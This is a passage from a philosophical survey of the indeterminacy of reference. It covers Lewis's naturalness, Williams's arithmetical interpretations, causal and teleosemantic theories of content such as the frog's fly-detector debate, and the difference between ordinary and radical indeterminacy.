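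In a footnote, Lewis adds that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. So naturalness, as he understands it, may not settle Quine's original example. But interpretations using rabbits and rabbit stages fit equally well, so on his measure even a small difference in naturalness ought to decide between them. If Lewis replies that the difference is too slight or too vague to count, he may also fail to rule out Quine's cosmic complements, since "the rest of the universe apart from a rabbit" adds about as much to the definition of a rabbit as "a brief temporal segment of a rabbit" does.

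Lewis could answer that rabbit stages resemble one another, whereas the universe minus a rabbit is almost as similar to the universe minus a kettle as it is to the universe minus another rabbit. This seems right, but it makes naturalness a matter of resemblance rather than the length of definitions.

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, points out more generally that we describe a permuted interpretation by starting from the standard one and adding the permutation, so every description we have of it is longer than our description of the standard one. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the two are equally natural, but it doesn't prove that the permuted interpretation has no shorter description.

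### Whether a naturalist can use it

Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and thought it incompatible with physicalism. Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, so a physicalist who takes physics at face value should accept the distinction between elite classes and others. He didn't insist that universals exist, since objective resemblance between things would be enough. We can say that all electrons are alike in charge without mentioning minds or words, so a naturalist may appeal to that resemblance.

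It is less clear why such facts should have anything to do with reference. The ancient Romans knew nothing about quarks, so why would what their words referred to depend on how long it takes to define things in terms of quarks?

Williams finds an answer in Lewis's account of scientific laws. We could add to a complete theory of particles a law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the enlarged theory would fit the facts equally well, but we reject it because it is less simple. Simplicity can't just mean having fewer and shorter axioms, because we could define "P" to apply to everything if the enlarged theory is true, and to nothing otherwise. The whole theory would then shrink to "Something is P". Lewis prevents this by requiring that we write theories in terms of natural properties before we compare them.

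Several theories of what a community's words refer to can fit the same facts about use. If we choose the simplest, measuring simplicity in Lewis's way, we get the one that assigns the most natural referents. Naturalness is then part of an ordinary preference for simple theories, not a special rule for blocking Putnam's argument. This is the best motivation for Lewis's proposal, but it assumes that a standard designed for fundamental physics also suits the study of language. Williams later came to doubt this assumption, asking whether population ecology is less simple than general relativity because its equations would be very long if written in the vocabulary of physics.

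### Shoes, string and sealing wax

Nobody has defined cats in the vocabulary of physics, and Williams says he has no idea how to define shoes, string or sealing wax that way. He considers three ways to measure naturalness without such definitions.

One could also count the basic properties of chemistry, biology and geology as perfectly natural. Definitions would then be shorter, though words for artefacts would still need to be defined. This is risky for a naturalist because psychology and semantics are also sciences. If belief or reference itself counted as perfectly natural, the theory would no longer explain reference in other terms.

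Another proposal is to take it as basic that one property is more natural than another, without measuring by how much. But an interpretation assigns referents to many words, and pairwise rankings may not add up. Suppose three interpretations, A, B and C, rank as follows:

| Word | Most natural referent | Next | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
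| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

A is better than B for two of the three words, B is better than C for two, and C is better than A for two. So no interpretation is best overall. Counting connectives avoids this problem because it gives each referent a number that can be added to the others.

Williams prefers to measure the length of definitions from a language like English instead of from physics. Unmodified English would make the theory circular, because it contains the word "refers", and would misinterpret speakers who divide things up differently. If a community has a colour word that covers slightly bluer shades than "green" does, the theory might imply that the word refers to green, just because English has a short word for green. Williams therefore suggests removing semantic terms from English, adding words for neighbouring shades and similar distinctions, and dropping words that rest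 on confusions. The revised language should produce sensible interpretations, but a property would then count as eligible because of its place on a revised list of our own concepts, not because of an objective division in nature.

### "Every", "and" and "not"

Lewis's measure also needs logical words. Suppose we use only "and" and "not". "Green and examined" then takes one connective, and "not both green and examined" takes two. If our only connective is instead the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both", the first takes three and the second takes one. The choice of connectives can therefore reverse the order of two properties, and a ranking of properties doesn't determine which connectives to use.

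Lewis's appeal to natural properties also doesn't determine what "every" ranges over. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, we can restrict "every" to a countable part of the world and leave all accepted sentences true. The predicates can stand for the same natural properties as before, so the naturalness of those properties gives no reason to reject the restriction.

Ted Sider holds that the candidate meanings of logical words can also be more or less natural. *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* calls this "logical naturalism" and treats it as a further claim that people who accept natural properties still dispute. Logical naturalism would give Lewis what he needs. But facts about which meaning of "every" matches the world's structure seem further from anything physics discovers than facts about charge.

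Williams defends the unrestricted "every" differently. Wanting there to be no suffering at all is different from wanting there to be none in some region, and it matters to us that we can have the first desire. This is a good reason to want a theory of reference that allows unrestricted thoughts. But to show that "every" is unrestricted, a naturalist would still have to find the fact that makes it so.

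### A rival built from numbers

In 2007 Williams argued that even if all these measurements made sense, an absurd interpretation could rank highest. His example comes from Leon Henkin's proof that every consistent theory of the usual logical form has a model. It isn't a reshuffled version of the standard interpretation, so it doesn't inherit the length of the standard definitions.

Take a theory with two sentences, "There is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We can build a model of it as follows:

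- Introduce a name for an example of each, so that "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog" join the theory.
- Settle every other sentence that uses these words, in any consistent way.
- Let "Fido" stand for the number 0 and "Betsy" for the number 1.
- Let "dog" apply to 0 and not to 1.

Both original sentences are now true of a world that contains only two numbers, and we did not need to know what a dog is to get this result.

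Williams applies this method to the sum of all the platitudes a community accepts. He assumes that these are consistent and don't imply that there are infinitely many things. The method then yields an interpretation on which every word concerns the whole numbers below some number *n*. A finite list of numbers can specify what each predicate applies to, so the whole interpretation has a finite length, say *m* connectives. Since these lists contain only numbers, *m* doesn't depend on what matter is made of.

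The length of the standard interpretation does depend on how many layers lie beneath dogs and tables. In a world just like ours from quarks upwards, but whose quarks consist of smaller particles, definitions of "dog" and "table" in fundamental terms are longer. Each further layer lengthens them again. After enough layers, the standard interpretation needs more than *m* connectives. Lewis's criteria then select the arithmetical interpretation, because it is shorter and both make all the platitudes true. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. Their inhabitants live among dogs and tables and behave exactly as we do, but on Lewis's criteria their words don't refer to dogs and tables.

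Williams thinks it incredible that a difference far too small for people to notice would change what they were talking about. Worse, our own world might be Pythagorean, because *m* and the length of a definition of "dog" in terms of quarks are both enormous and nobody knows which is larger.

One might object that numbers aren't among the fundamental properties of physics, so the two lengths aren't comparable. Williams replies that if arithmetical terms have a finite definition that is the same in every world, it adds only a fixed amount to *m*, and with enough further layers of matter the other length will still be greater. A more promising response is to reject his premise that only the lowest level of physics contains perfectly natural properties. If biology contains some too, adding layers below the quarks doesn't make "dog" any harder to define. But that brings back the question of which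 sciences to include.

### O'Leary, Daniels and the beer

In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson replies that Williams refutes a theory Lewis didn't hold. Lewis said in 1984 that he was starting with words only because Putnam did, and that it would be better to start with beliefs and desires. In Lewis's own theory, people speak a language if they have a convention of being truthful in it and of trusting others who use it. A sentence's meaning therefore depends on the beliefs speakers express with it and hearers form in response.

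Weatherson imagines that O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and that Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. The walk makes sense if the sentence is about beer, but a fact about numbers would give Daniels no reason to make it. Michael Morreau suggested that the walk might be a remark about numbers in some sign language. Weatherson replied with an example of an action that took more effort. He and his family, including an infant, had left Lower Manhattan after hearing the mayor say that it was being evacuated before a hurricane. Nobody would go to that much trouble to make a remark about numbers, especially to someone who couldn't see it.

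This is a convincing reply to the arithmetical interpretation, and Williams had not claimed that his argument refuted Lewis's convention-based theory. But the reply doesn't exclude permutations that preserve the truth conditions of every sentence. Under such a permutation, O'Leary's sentence is still true exactly when the beer is in the fridge, so Daniels's walk makes as much sense as before.

Weatherson's rule of thumb for single words is that a predicate stands for the most natural property that fits both the things speakers apply it to and what hearers then expect of those things. He recommends the rule for questions such as whether "green" means green or grue in a language we otherwise understand, and denies that it is a complete theory of meaning. It therefore isn't meant to help when the referents of all the words are in question at once.

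The dispute over what Lewis believed depends partly on this gap. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride take him at his word and read him as a global descriptivist who used naturalness to prevent radical indeterminacy of reference, provided that naturalness had first prevented radical indeterminacy in thought. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks naturalness was never part of Lewis's theory of words. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz considers a compromise on which conventions determine the truth conditions of sentences, and naturalness only breaks ties between assignments of referents to words that yield the same truth conditions. He asks what problem this would solve, and why anyone should want natural referents rather than ones that linguists find easy to work with.

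If a theory of meaning only has to deliver truth conditions, Schwarz's question has no good answer, and we can leave the tie unbroken, as Davidson recommended. But a naturalist who thinks that "beer" really refers to beer needs a reason to think that naturalness breaks the tie.

### Reference by convention

Hartry Field's *Conventionalism and Instrumentalism in Semantics* (1975) suggests there may be no deep reason. Suppose again that a permutation swaps every cat with a cherry. We can say that a cherry causes\* an utterance whenever the cat swapped with it causes that utterance. As Williams explains, Field observes that we can then define a second relation, reference\*, which connects "cat" with cherries and gives every sentence its usual truth conditions. Both relations exist, and neither definition uses semantic terms. Our word "refers" stands for reference and not reference\*, but Field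 regards this as fundamentally a convention. We could have described language in terms of reference\* without losing anything of substance. Williams compares the choice to driving on the left or the right.

Putnam claims that a causal theory is just more theory, since the word "causes" can itself be reinterpreted. Field instead keeps the usual meaning of "causes", accepts that "cat" refers to cats, and asks why this relation between word and thing deserves more attention than its rival.

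Williams extends the argument to Lewis. A property is natural\* if the things that have it are the replacements of the things that have some natural property. A theorist who prefers natural\* referents will say that "cat" refers\* to cherries, but will agree with Lewis about when each sentence is true. Williams concludes that the choice of which properties are especially eligible may be conventional. Some conventions are still better than others. A rule that traffic changes sides at midday would be possible but perverse. He thinks the same of a theory based on naturalness\*, because it is needlessly complicated and attributes needlessly complicated thoughts to speakers.

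But he measures complexity by natural properties, and his opponent could measure it by natural\* ones. To resist this, he borrows Sider's view that inquiry aims to describe the world in terms that match its structure, as well as to reach true beliefs. Shamik Dasgupta has questioned preferences of this kind. One can define a rival to naturalness, related to it as grue is to green, and a corresponding value for theories stated in its terms. Dasgupta asks what makes our own standard objectively better. In a January 2026 draft, he returns to Putnam's paradox and argues that Putnam didn't take his attack far enough.

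Field's argument assumes that reference only has to explain truth conditions. Devitt's example of a woman stroking his cat gives some reason to doubt this. Her thought refers\* to a cherry, which she may never have seen. Anyone explaining her action in terms of the cherry would first have to use the permutation to get back to the cat.

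## Causal and biological theories of content, from the 1970s on

If Devitt is right that reference has to explain what people do, the causes and history of "cat" rule out cherries as what the word refers to. But they may not rule out things found wherever a cat is, such as its surface or its present stage. From the 1970s on, naturalists proposed several rules for choosing among these candidates, first for words and later for states of mind and brain.

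### Dubbing and borrowing

Kripke started from speakers who know too little about a person for any description to fix whom they mean. Almost everyone who has heard of Giuseppe Peano thinks he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but as Devitt notes, Richard Dedekind discovered them. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits that description, people who use the name would be talking about Dedekind.

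On Kripke's account, somebody introduces a name in the presence of its bearer, which he calls a baptism and others call a dubbing. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. A use of "Peano" today refers to Peano because a chain of such exchanges leads back to him, even if nobody now alive believes anything true about him. Kripke and Putnam said much the same about words for natural kinds. Someone points at samples of a yellow metal and introduces the word "gold", which then applies to everything with the same internal structure as the samples. For gold, that structure is having atomic number 79, which nobody knew for thousands of years.

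Kripke didn't offer his causal account of names as a naturalistic theory. Papic points out in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* that Kripke requires people who borrow a name to intend to refer to the same thing as those they got it from. A naturalist would have to replace that intention with something like a habit of copying, but the initial dubbing is harder to describe without mental terms.

### One animal, many candidates

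Suppose a speaker points at an animal and says "I name that kind of thing 'cat'". Her dubbing is causally linked to the whole animal, to its present stage, and to the front surface that reflects light to her eyes. The animal also belongs to a species, a genus and the class of mammals, and may be somebody's pet, and the dubbing is causally linked to these kinds too. Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem in 1983, because a causal theorist has to explain why the word attaches to the animal *qua* cat (as a cat) and not *qua* mammal or pet.

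Devitt and Sterelny concluded that the speaker must also have a description in mind, such as "that animal species". Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, objects that "animal species" then needs a referent too, and that children learn "dog" before "animal". Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, raises the worry that the causal theory ends up depending on an unexplained ability to mean one thing and not another.

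Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that no description is necessary to fix what a word stands for. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the heat causes the break, not the acidity. Likewise, if Adam meets a strange animal in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", Deutsch thinks he says it because the animal is an elephant, not because it is grey or loud.

Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, applies a standard test to this proposal. A property is causally relevant to an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. In the beaker example, the acid's heat passes and its acidity fails, but the thinness of the glass also passes. This is harmless for the beaker, since a breakage can have many causes, but the test must pick out a single cause if it is to give a word a determinate referent. At Adam's dubbing, every link between the elephant and his utterance also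 passes, as do his own intentions. Being an elephant may not pass at all, because Adam would have said the same thing if the animal had been a lifelike robot.

Reinikainen's solution is to choose the property that explains the others. A cat's genes and ancestry explain why it has whiskers and why it hunts, but having whiskers doesn't explain why it is a cat, and being a mammal doesn't explain everything that cats have in common. A naturalist can accept this ranking, since it doesn't depend on what the speaker has in mind. But people can also introduce the words "mammal" and "pet" by pointing at the same cat, whose genes and ancestry are the same each time. Papic has a similar objection to Penelope Maddy's earlier proposal that a new word stands for the most natural kind the speaker's brain detects. If that were true, it would be hard to explain how anyone names anything less natural.

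A better answer for the naturalist appeals to how speakers use words after the ceremony. They apply "mammal" to dogs and whales but refuse to call a dog a cat. Later groundings and dispositions to refuse can therefore exclude mammals as the referent of "cat" without any description in the speaker's mind. But they can't exclude the surfaces or stages of cats, because no cat appears without them.

This answer also relies on what speakers are disposed to say, and they are sometimes disposed to say false things. Devitt's example is someone who sees a muddy zebra and thinks "horse". We need a reason to count this as a mistake rather than as evidence that her word "horse" applies to muddy zebras.

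### Information and error

Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* (2016) that if sentences get their meaning from thoughts, we still have to explain how thoughts get theirs. Several philosophers looked for a rule that would apply to thoughts directly.

Fred Dretske proposed a theory of content based on information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that something is F if and only if, given the signal and the background conditions, the probability that it is F is 1. If trees of some species grow exactly one ring a year, a stump with 40 rings carries the information that the tree lived for 40 years, whether or not anyone counts them.

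The rule has difficulty with error. Suppose horses cause 95 out of 100 of a person's "horse" thoughts and muddy zebras cause the other five. Given the thought, the probability that a horse is present is only 0.95, but the probability that a horse or a muddy zebra is present is 1. Her thought therefore carries only the information that one or the other is there, so it is not mistaken even when a zebra causes it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Dretske answered that only the learning period counts, when a teacher corrects the learner until only horses prompt the thought. Jerry Fodor objected that a muddy zebra would have prompted it during that period too, if one had walked by.

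Under Fodor's rule of asymmetric dependence, "horse" thoughts are about horses if horses cause them and anything else causes them only because horses do, but horses would cause them even if nothing else did. If horses stopped causing the thought, muddy zebras would stop causing it too. But if the thinker learned to spot stripes under mud, zebras would stop causing it and horses would not. The zebra link therefore depends on the horse link, and a "horse" thought caused by a zebra is an error.

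But the obvious explanation of why muddy zebras would stop causing the thought is that the thinker takes them for horses, which already assumes that her thought is about horses. Fodor replied that his rule requires only that the dependence exist, whatever explains it. That is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but it leaves a naturalist without the explanation she wanted.

The rule may also pick out the wrong link in the causal chain. Horses cause "horse" thoughts by producing certain patterns on the retina. If those patterns stopped causing the thought, the sight of a horse would stop causing it too. But if horses came to look different, the old patterns would still cause it. This suggests that the thought is about patterns on the retina. Fodor answered that it can't be about any particular pattern, because horses produce an endless variety of them and hoofbeats can prompt the thought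 as well. His answer is convincing for people but less so for an animal with only one way of detecting its prey.

### Biological function

Another way to allow for error is to start from what a mechanism is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories all hold that standards of correct representation depend at least partly on standards of proper functioning. Papineau's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (1998) gives the usual definition of function, on which a trait has the function of doing Y if and only if it is present now because selection favoured earlier versions of it for doing Y. Something can have a function it rarely performs. Devitt's example is sperm, almost all of which fail to fertilise an egg.

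In 1984, Ruth Millikan proposed that what a signal represents depends on its consumers, the mechanisms that respond to it. The signal represents the condition that explains how the consumers' response helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap represents danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Dretske's 1981 rule couldn't give the slap this content, because the probability of danger given a slap is far below 1.

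Papineau applies the same approach mainly to beliefs and desires. A desire is for the result that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief represents the condition under which the actions it prompts will satisfy desires. A belief that leads a thirsty walker behind a rock is true if there is water there.

Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. On her view, a signal represents the features that the mechanism has the function of responding to, and the mechanism must be able to discriminate these features. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, reports one of her arguments, which is that if a frog's detection mechanism is working normally, we shouldn't count it as an error when the frog snaps at a small black object that isn't a fly. Millikan would say that the frog has made a mistake, because it has caught something it can't eat.

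### Frogs, toads and cardboard worms

The frog became the standard example because of *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded the activity of single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. Some of these fibres responded strongly when a small dark object moved into view. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers about seven inches from the frog's eye, one of these fibres did not respond. It responded vigorously when they moved an object one degree wide, about the size of a fly, across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

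According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, philosophers used this example for two decades with little more detail than that, until Neander updated the biology in 2006. She relied on Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments with toads. Ewert put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved black cardboard shapes round it at a constant speed, and counted how often it turned towards them. When strips 2.5 millimetres wide moved lengthwise, as a worm does, the toad turned more often towards longer ones. When the same strips moved upright, with their long side across the direction of movement, it turned less often towards longer ones. T5-2 cells in the toad's brain also respond more strongly to worm-like movement. After Ewert damaged a neighbouring region of the brain, toads also snapped at upright strips and at large moving objects that healthy toads avoid.

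Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, sets out the main candidates for what the frog's signal represents. Each candidate implies different conditions under which the signal is correct, although these conditions usually occur together in a frog's normal surroundings.

| Candidate | Which theory selects it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Sterelny's, from 1990 | Flies are what the mechanism normally enables frogs to catch |
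| Frog food | Millikan's | Snapping helped the frog's ancestors when it got them food |
| Small dark moving thing | Neander's, and Fodor's rule if we ignore the retina | The cells respond to these features, and flies set them off only by having them |
| Pattern on the retina | Dretske's 1981 rule and Fodor's, if we apply them strictly | The pattern sets off the signal whether an insect, a pellet or a moving shadow produced it |

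The experiments alone don't settle the matter, because their results are compatible with every theory in the table. A toad that turns towards cardboard is making a mistake if its cells represent food, but is right if they represent something worm-like in motion. Neander's theory still allows for error, as when a toad with brain damage snaps at an upright strip. Egan agrees that "worm-like" describes what the cells respond to better than "toad food" does, since food that doesn't move like a worm has no effect on them. But this is a reason to adopt Neander's candidate only if content depends on what sets the cells off, which Millikan denies.

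### Which property, and how far away

The frog example raises two separate problems. The first is which property the signal represents, since the same insect is a fly, food, small and dark. The second is which link in the causal chain the signal refers to, since the insect, the light it reflects and the pattern on the retina all help to cause the signal.

Biological function is most helpful in deciding whether a frog's visual state represents an insect or the retinal pattern the insect produces. A retinal pattern with no insect behind it never fed a frog, so Millikan's rule doesn't select the pattern. Neander argues that the frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, and not the reverse. Both answers are better than Fodor's for simple animals, because neither depends on how many patterns an insect can produce.

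If content depends on the consumer's needs, a signal can also refer to something that never caused it. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus that are attracted to the red light of the setting sun. They climb hills at dusk to get nearer to it, and so escape the snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. No living kimu has ever met a snorf. A theory that bases content on why the behaviour was useful implies that the kimus represent the direction free of snorfs, while Neander's implies that they represent something red. Pietroski thought it absurd that they could represent anything about snorfs. Shea accepts that they do, and gives little weight to intuitions about such cases because people probably imagine the kimus enjoying a conscious view of the sunset.

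Selection is less helpful in choosing among properties of the same insect. Fodor objected that natural selection depends on how many flies a frog eats, not on how we describe them. Millikan can answer that snapping was useful because the flies were food, and Neander can answer that the cells fired because the flies were dark. In each case, the other property doesn't explain the result. Both are right, because they are explaining different parts of the same process. A naturalist who wants a single referent has to find a reason to prefer one part.

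### Shea's account

Shea's theory is a recent attempt to give that reason. It begins with what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised it. Getting food, for example, is a task function of the frog. For machines, deliberate design can replace this history.

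On Shea's account, an internal state represents a condition, in the cases considered here, if the correlation between them plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The signal in the frog's eye correlates with small dark things, but this explains how the frog got fed only if we add that small dark things are usually nutritious, so the correlation's role is mediated. The signal also correlates with nutritious flying objects, and this explains the feeding without the added premise. Shea concludes that the signal represents a nutritious flying object. Different cells prompt the frog to strike in different directions, so each represents such an object at a particular place.

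For Shea, the correlation doesn't have to be perfect, as it did for Dretske, but it must explain the system's success. Many animals have states that track roughly how many things are in front of them. These states also correlate with the total surface area of the things. But animals learn to use the states for many kinds of objects and choices, and number explains their success across these cases, so the states represent number. Shea also excludes contrived contents such as "a fly within the frog's light cone" (roughly, a fly close enough in space and time to affect it), because scientific explanations don't generally use such properties. This resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties, but here a property qualifies by explaining something the animal does, not by having a short definition in physics.

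Egan replies that all these correlations are equally objective, and that the frog uses the correlation with small dark things just as much as the one with food. Mentioning food gives a neater explanation because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients, but the preference for neat explanations is a fact about theorists rather than frogs. Shea had already answered this charge in his book, arguing that explanatory relations hold independently of our interests and that other sciences rely on them too.

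Egan has the stronger argument in the case of the frog. Snapping would not have helped the frog's ancestors if small dark things had not been food. It also would not have helped if their food had been large and pale, because the cells would not have detected it. Both facts are objective, and the mechanism's success depended on both. But Egan's argument doesn't make every candidate equally good. Kettles play no part in any explanation of how frogs got fed. Quine's sort of proxy, the whole universe except a fly, could play a part only if we first used it to work out where the fly was.

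Egan also makes the stronger claim that talk of content is a convenient gloss on the science. She argues that biologists can say everything they want to about how toads recognise prey in terms of cells, causes and correlations. Shea responds that anyone who accepts that these correlations explain success and failure already accepts representation in his sense. This disagreement matters less than it seems to for a naturalist about reference, who wants to know which physical facts connect a signal with the world, because Egan and Shea largely agree about those facts.

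### Accepting some indeterminate content

Shea doesn't claim that his theory always selects one candidate. He sees no reason to expect that a system as simple as the frog's could distinguish flying insects from flying nutritious objects, and he considers the remaining indeterminacy unobjectionable. More complex systems may have less of it, because their parts must make sense together. In one experiment he discusses, people or animals see moving coloured dots on a screen and judge either the main colour or the main direction. One brain state could represent that most of the dots are red, or that red is the predominant colour by density. Another state, which registers the kind of judgement that will earn a reward, has two matching readings. Either reading explains the choices if it is applied to both states. Field likewise had to correlate the candidates for "gavagai" and "sanu".

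Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends a general version of this attitude, which he calls indeterminacy realism. He argues that some representations have indeterminate content, and that vague words show this need not be a disaster for a theory. In a later paper, Bergman (2024) concludes that the indeterminacy of biological theories is probably not the same as vagueness, but still thinks the theories can tolerate it. Others want to remove the indeterminacy, including Artiga, who argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing theories have failed to solve the problem and proposes a new one, also based on explanation.

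The realist position seems right for frogs, since nothing anyone has described in their behaviour or history requires us to choose between insects and food. It is harder to accept for people, who can say that a plastic fly is not food and that a worm is not a fly. A naturalist may use those abilities, since they are physical facts too. A person who tells flies from food in many tasks has states whose success depends on flies in some tasks and on food in others, so the reason for indeterminacy in the frog doesn't apply to her.

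Quine's original candidates remain even in her case. A comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* points out, using cows as the example, that natural relations don't seem to separate whole animals from their stages and undetached parts. Functions don't either. A frog's ancestors got fed whenever there was an undetached part of a fly in front of them, and the present stage of a fly is what reflects the light. Shea could say that whole flies give better explanations, but Egan could again ask whose standard of "better" this is. The candidates are at least closely related, since they occupy overlapping regions of space and time. This ordinary indeterminacy is much less than the permutation arguments would imply.

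So causal and biological theories give a naturalist good reason to reject radical indeterminacy for states and words that guide people's dealings with things they perceive. One could still define a rival relation that connects the frog's signal with cherries, as Field did for "cat", but it would not explain how frogs got food. The theories are much less complete for the rest of language. No causal relation connects "seven" with a number. Shea limits his account to states simpler than beliefs and conscious experiences. Millikan's account is more ambitious, but as Devitt observes, she has to show that even a belief nobody could have inherited, such as "computers make writing easier", has a biological function that connects it with computers.

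## Ordinary and radical indeterminacy, and whether our own words are affected

Causal theories may leave open whether "cat" refers to cats or to their surfaces, which is ordinary indeterminacy. If the permutation arguments are sound, cherries are also a candidate, and the reference of almost every other word is just as indeterminate, which is radical indeterminacy.

Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, calls the two kinds "moderate" and "extreme", and illustrates the moderate kind with "Kilimanjaro". The mountain has no sharp edge, so a huge number of slightly different masses of rock are equally good candidates for what the name refers to. But all of them look like a mountain and are in the same part of Africa. If reference were radically indeterminate, Sydney and small furry creatures orbiting distant stars would be as good candidates for what "London" refers to as London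 is.

### How the two kinds compare

| Word | How many candidates? | How alike are they? | Do ordinary sentences lose their truth value? | Could further use settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kilimanjaro" | Too many to count | Almost the same rock | Only those about its exact edge or size | Yes, surveyors could agree on a boundary |
| Newton's "mass" | Two | Nearly equal at low speeds | Some, such as the momentum law | Yes, and many physicists now use it only for rest mass |
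| "Gavagai" | A handful | They overlap in space and time | No, if the word for "same" changes to match | Not if Quine's rival manuals fit everything villagers would say |
| "i", a square root of −1 | Two | Exactly alike | No | No |
| Any word, if the permutation arguments work | As many as there are objects | They need have nothing in common | No | No |

The indeterminacy in the last row is radical because the candidate referents need not resemble each other and almost every word is affected. The number of candidates matters less. "Kilimanjaro" has more than anyone could list, but this worries nobody because they differ only over a few boulders at the base.

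Some ordinary indeterminacy leaves the truth value of a sentence unsettled. For example, no fact settles whether Newton's momentum law is true. Radical indeterminacy doesn't have this effect, because permuting what words refer to leaves every sentence with the truth value it had.

Speakers can often remove ordinary indeterminacy by deciding what a word will stand for, though this fixes only later uses. No such decision would remove radical indeterminacy, because a permutation also reinterprets the words speakers use to announce the decision. A causal theorist can reply that people's dealings with cats long ago ruled out cherries as what "cat" refers to.

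### Two square roots of −1

The row for "i" comes from a 1996 example by Robert Brandom, which Field discusses in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Mathematicians use "i" for one of the two numbers whose square is −1, and the other is −i. In the example, some English speakers lose contact with everyone else before anyone has thought of these numbers, then work out the same mathematics themselves. They call the two square roots "/" and "\\". Should we translate "/" as "i" or as "−i"?

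Nothing in their mathematics could tell us, because exchanging i and −i leaves addition and multiplication as they are. Take 2 + 3i and 1 + 4i:

- Their sum is 3 + 7i. After the exchange they become 2 − 3i and 1 − 4i, whose sum is 3 − 7i.
- Their product is −10 + 11i. After the exchange, the product is −10 − 11i.

In both cases the new result is the old one with i and −i exchanged. This always happens. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and the product of a − bi and c − di is (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i. Any true equation about i is therefore also true of −i. (Words that mathematicians define by means of i, such as "imaginary part", have to change with it.)

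The numbers 1 and −1 are not alike in this way, because 1 is its own square and −1 isn't. If "1" referred to −1 and "times" kept its usual meaning, "1 times 1 is 1" would be false.

We could still use a permutation argument to interpret "1" as referring to −1, but we would have to reinterpret "times" as well. Suppose every numeral refers to the negative of its usual referent, and "times" stands for the operation of multiplying two numbers and then reversing the sign. "1 times 1 is 1" now means that this operation takes −1 and −1 to −1, which is true because their product is 1 and reversing the sign gives −1. But the sentence is true only because "times" now stands for an operation nobody meant by it. Exchanging i and −i doesn't require reinterpreting "times".

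This explains why many people accept that "i" is indeterminate but refuse to believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. The naturalist can point to many differences between cats and cherries. Cats cause people to say "cat", and the relation that "is on" must stand for after a permutation is far more contrived than the usual one. Neither point helps with i and −i, because numbers cause nothing and the two roots are exactly alike, so neither is more natural than the other.

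Some philosophers hold that a numeral refers to a position in a structure. "3" would then refer to the fourth position in the series that starts with 0, whatever objects occupy the series. Field thinks this may answer the worry that "3" could refer to any object at all. But he observes that it doesn't help with "i", because nothing in the structure of the complex numbers distinguishes the position of i from that of −i.

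If numbers exist, as Field assumes here, "i" shows that a word can lack a determinate referent without being defective. It doesn't support the claim that "cat" lacks one too, because the argument depends on a symmetry that cats and cherries lack.

### Quine on the mother tongue

If no fact settles which root "/" refers to, it would be odd if some fact settled it for our own "i". Field calls it "grossly chauvinistic" to suppose that we can single out one of the roots when nobody else can. But then it seems we can't say that "i" refers to i, although every competent speaker appears to know that it does. Quine raised this puzzle in 1969 for ordinary words such as "rabbit".

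George illustrates the puzzle with an English speaker, Smith, who is disposed to use every word exactly as Quine does. Quine argues that one could correctly take Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to something other than rabbits. Smith could argue the same about Quine's word, on the same evidence. Yet Quine insists that his own word refers to rabbits. He can't appeal to private knowledge of his intentions, because he thinks only publicly observable facts bear on reference.

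George finds the answer in Quine's view that to say what someone else's word refers to is only to translate it. A speaker who says "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" of their own word isn't translating. Any speaker of the language accepts that sentence automatically, and Quine thinks every inquiry has to start from some language whose words the inquirer takes at face value. Quine could imagine himself as Smith, wondering what the man called Quine means by "rabbit", but he would then be treating Quine's words as foreign and taking some other words at face value.

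This removes the contradiction, because Quine isn't claiming to have a connection with rabbits that Smith lacks. But it leaves the naturalist's question open. If the facts about Smith don't connect his word with rabbits in particular, the same kind of facts about Quine don't connect his word with them either, however automatically he accepts the sentence.

### Leeds's denial and Field's answer

Stephen Leeds took a firmer position in 1997. He allowed that words in earlier theories can be indeterminate but denied that our own can be. Field thinks that Leeds's reason is probably a disquotational view of reference, a form of deflationism on which sentences of this form more or less define "refers" for our own language:

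- If b exists, then "b" refers to b and to nothing else.

These sentences are called "disquotational" because they remove the quotation marks from a word. We can use them for our own words without any matching, but to say what someone else's word refers to, we first have to match it with one of ours. For an old word such as "heavier than", there may be no best match.

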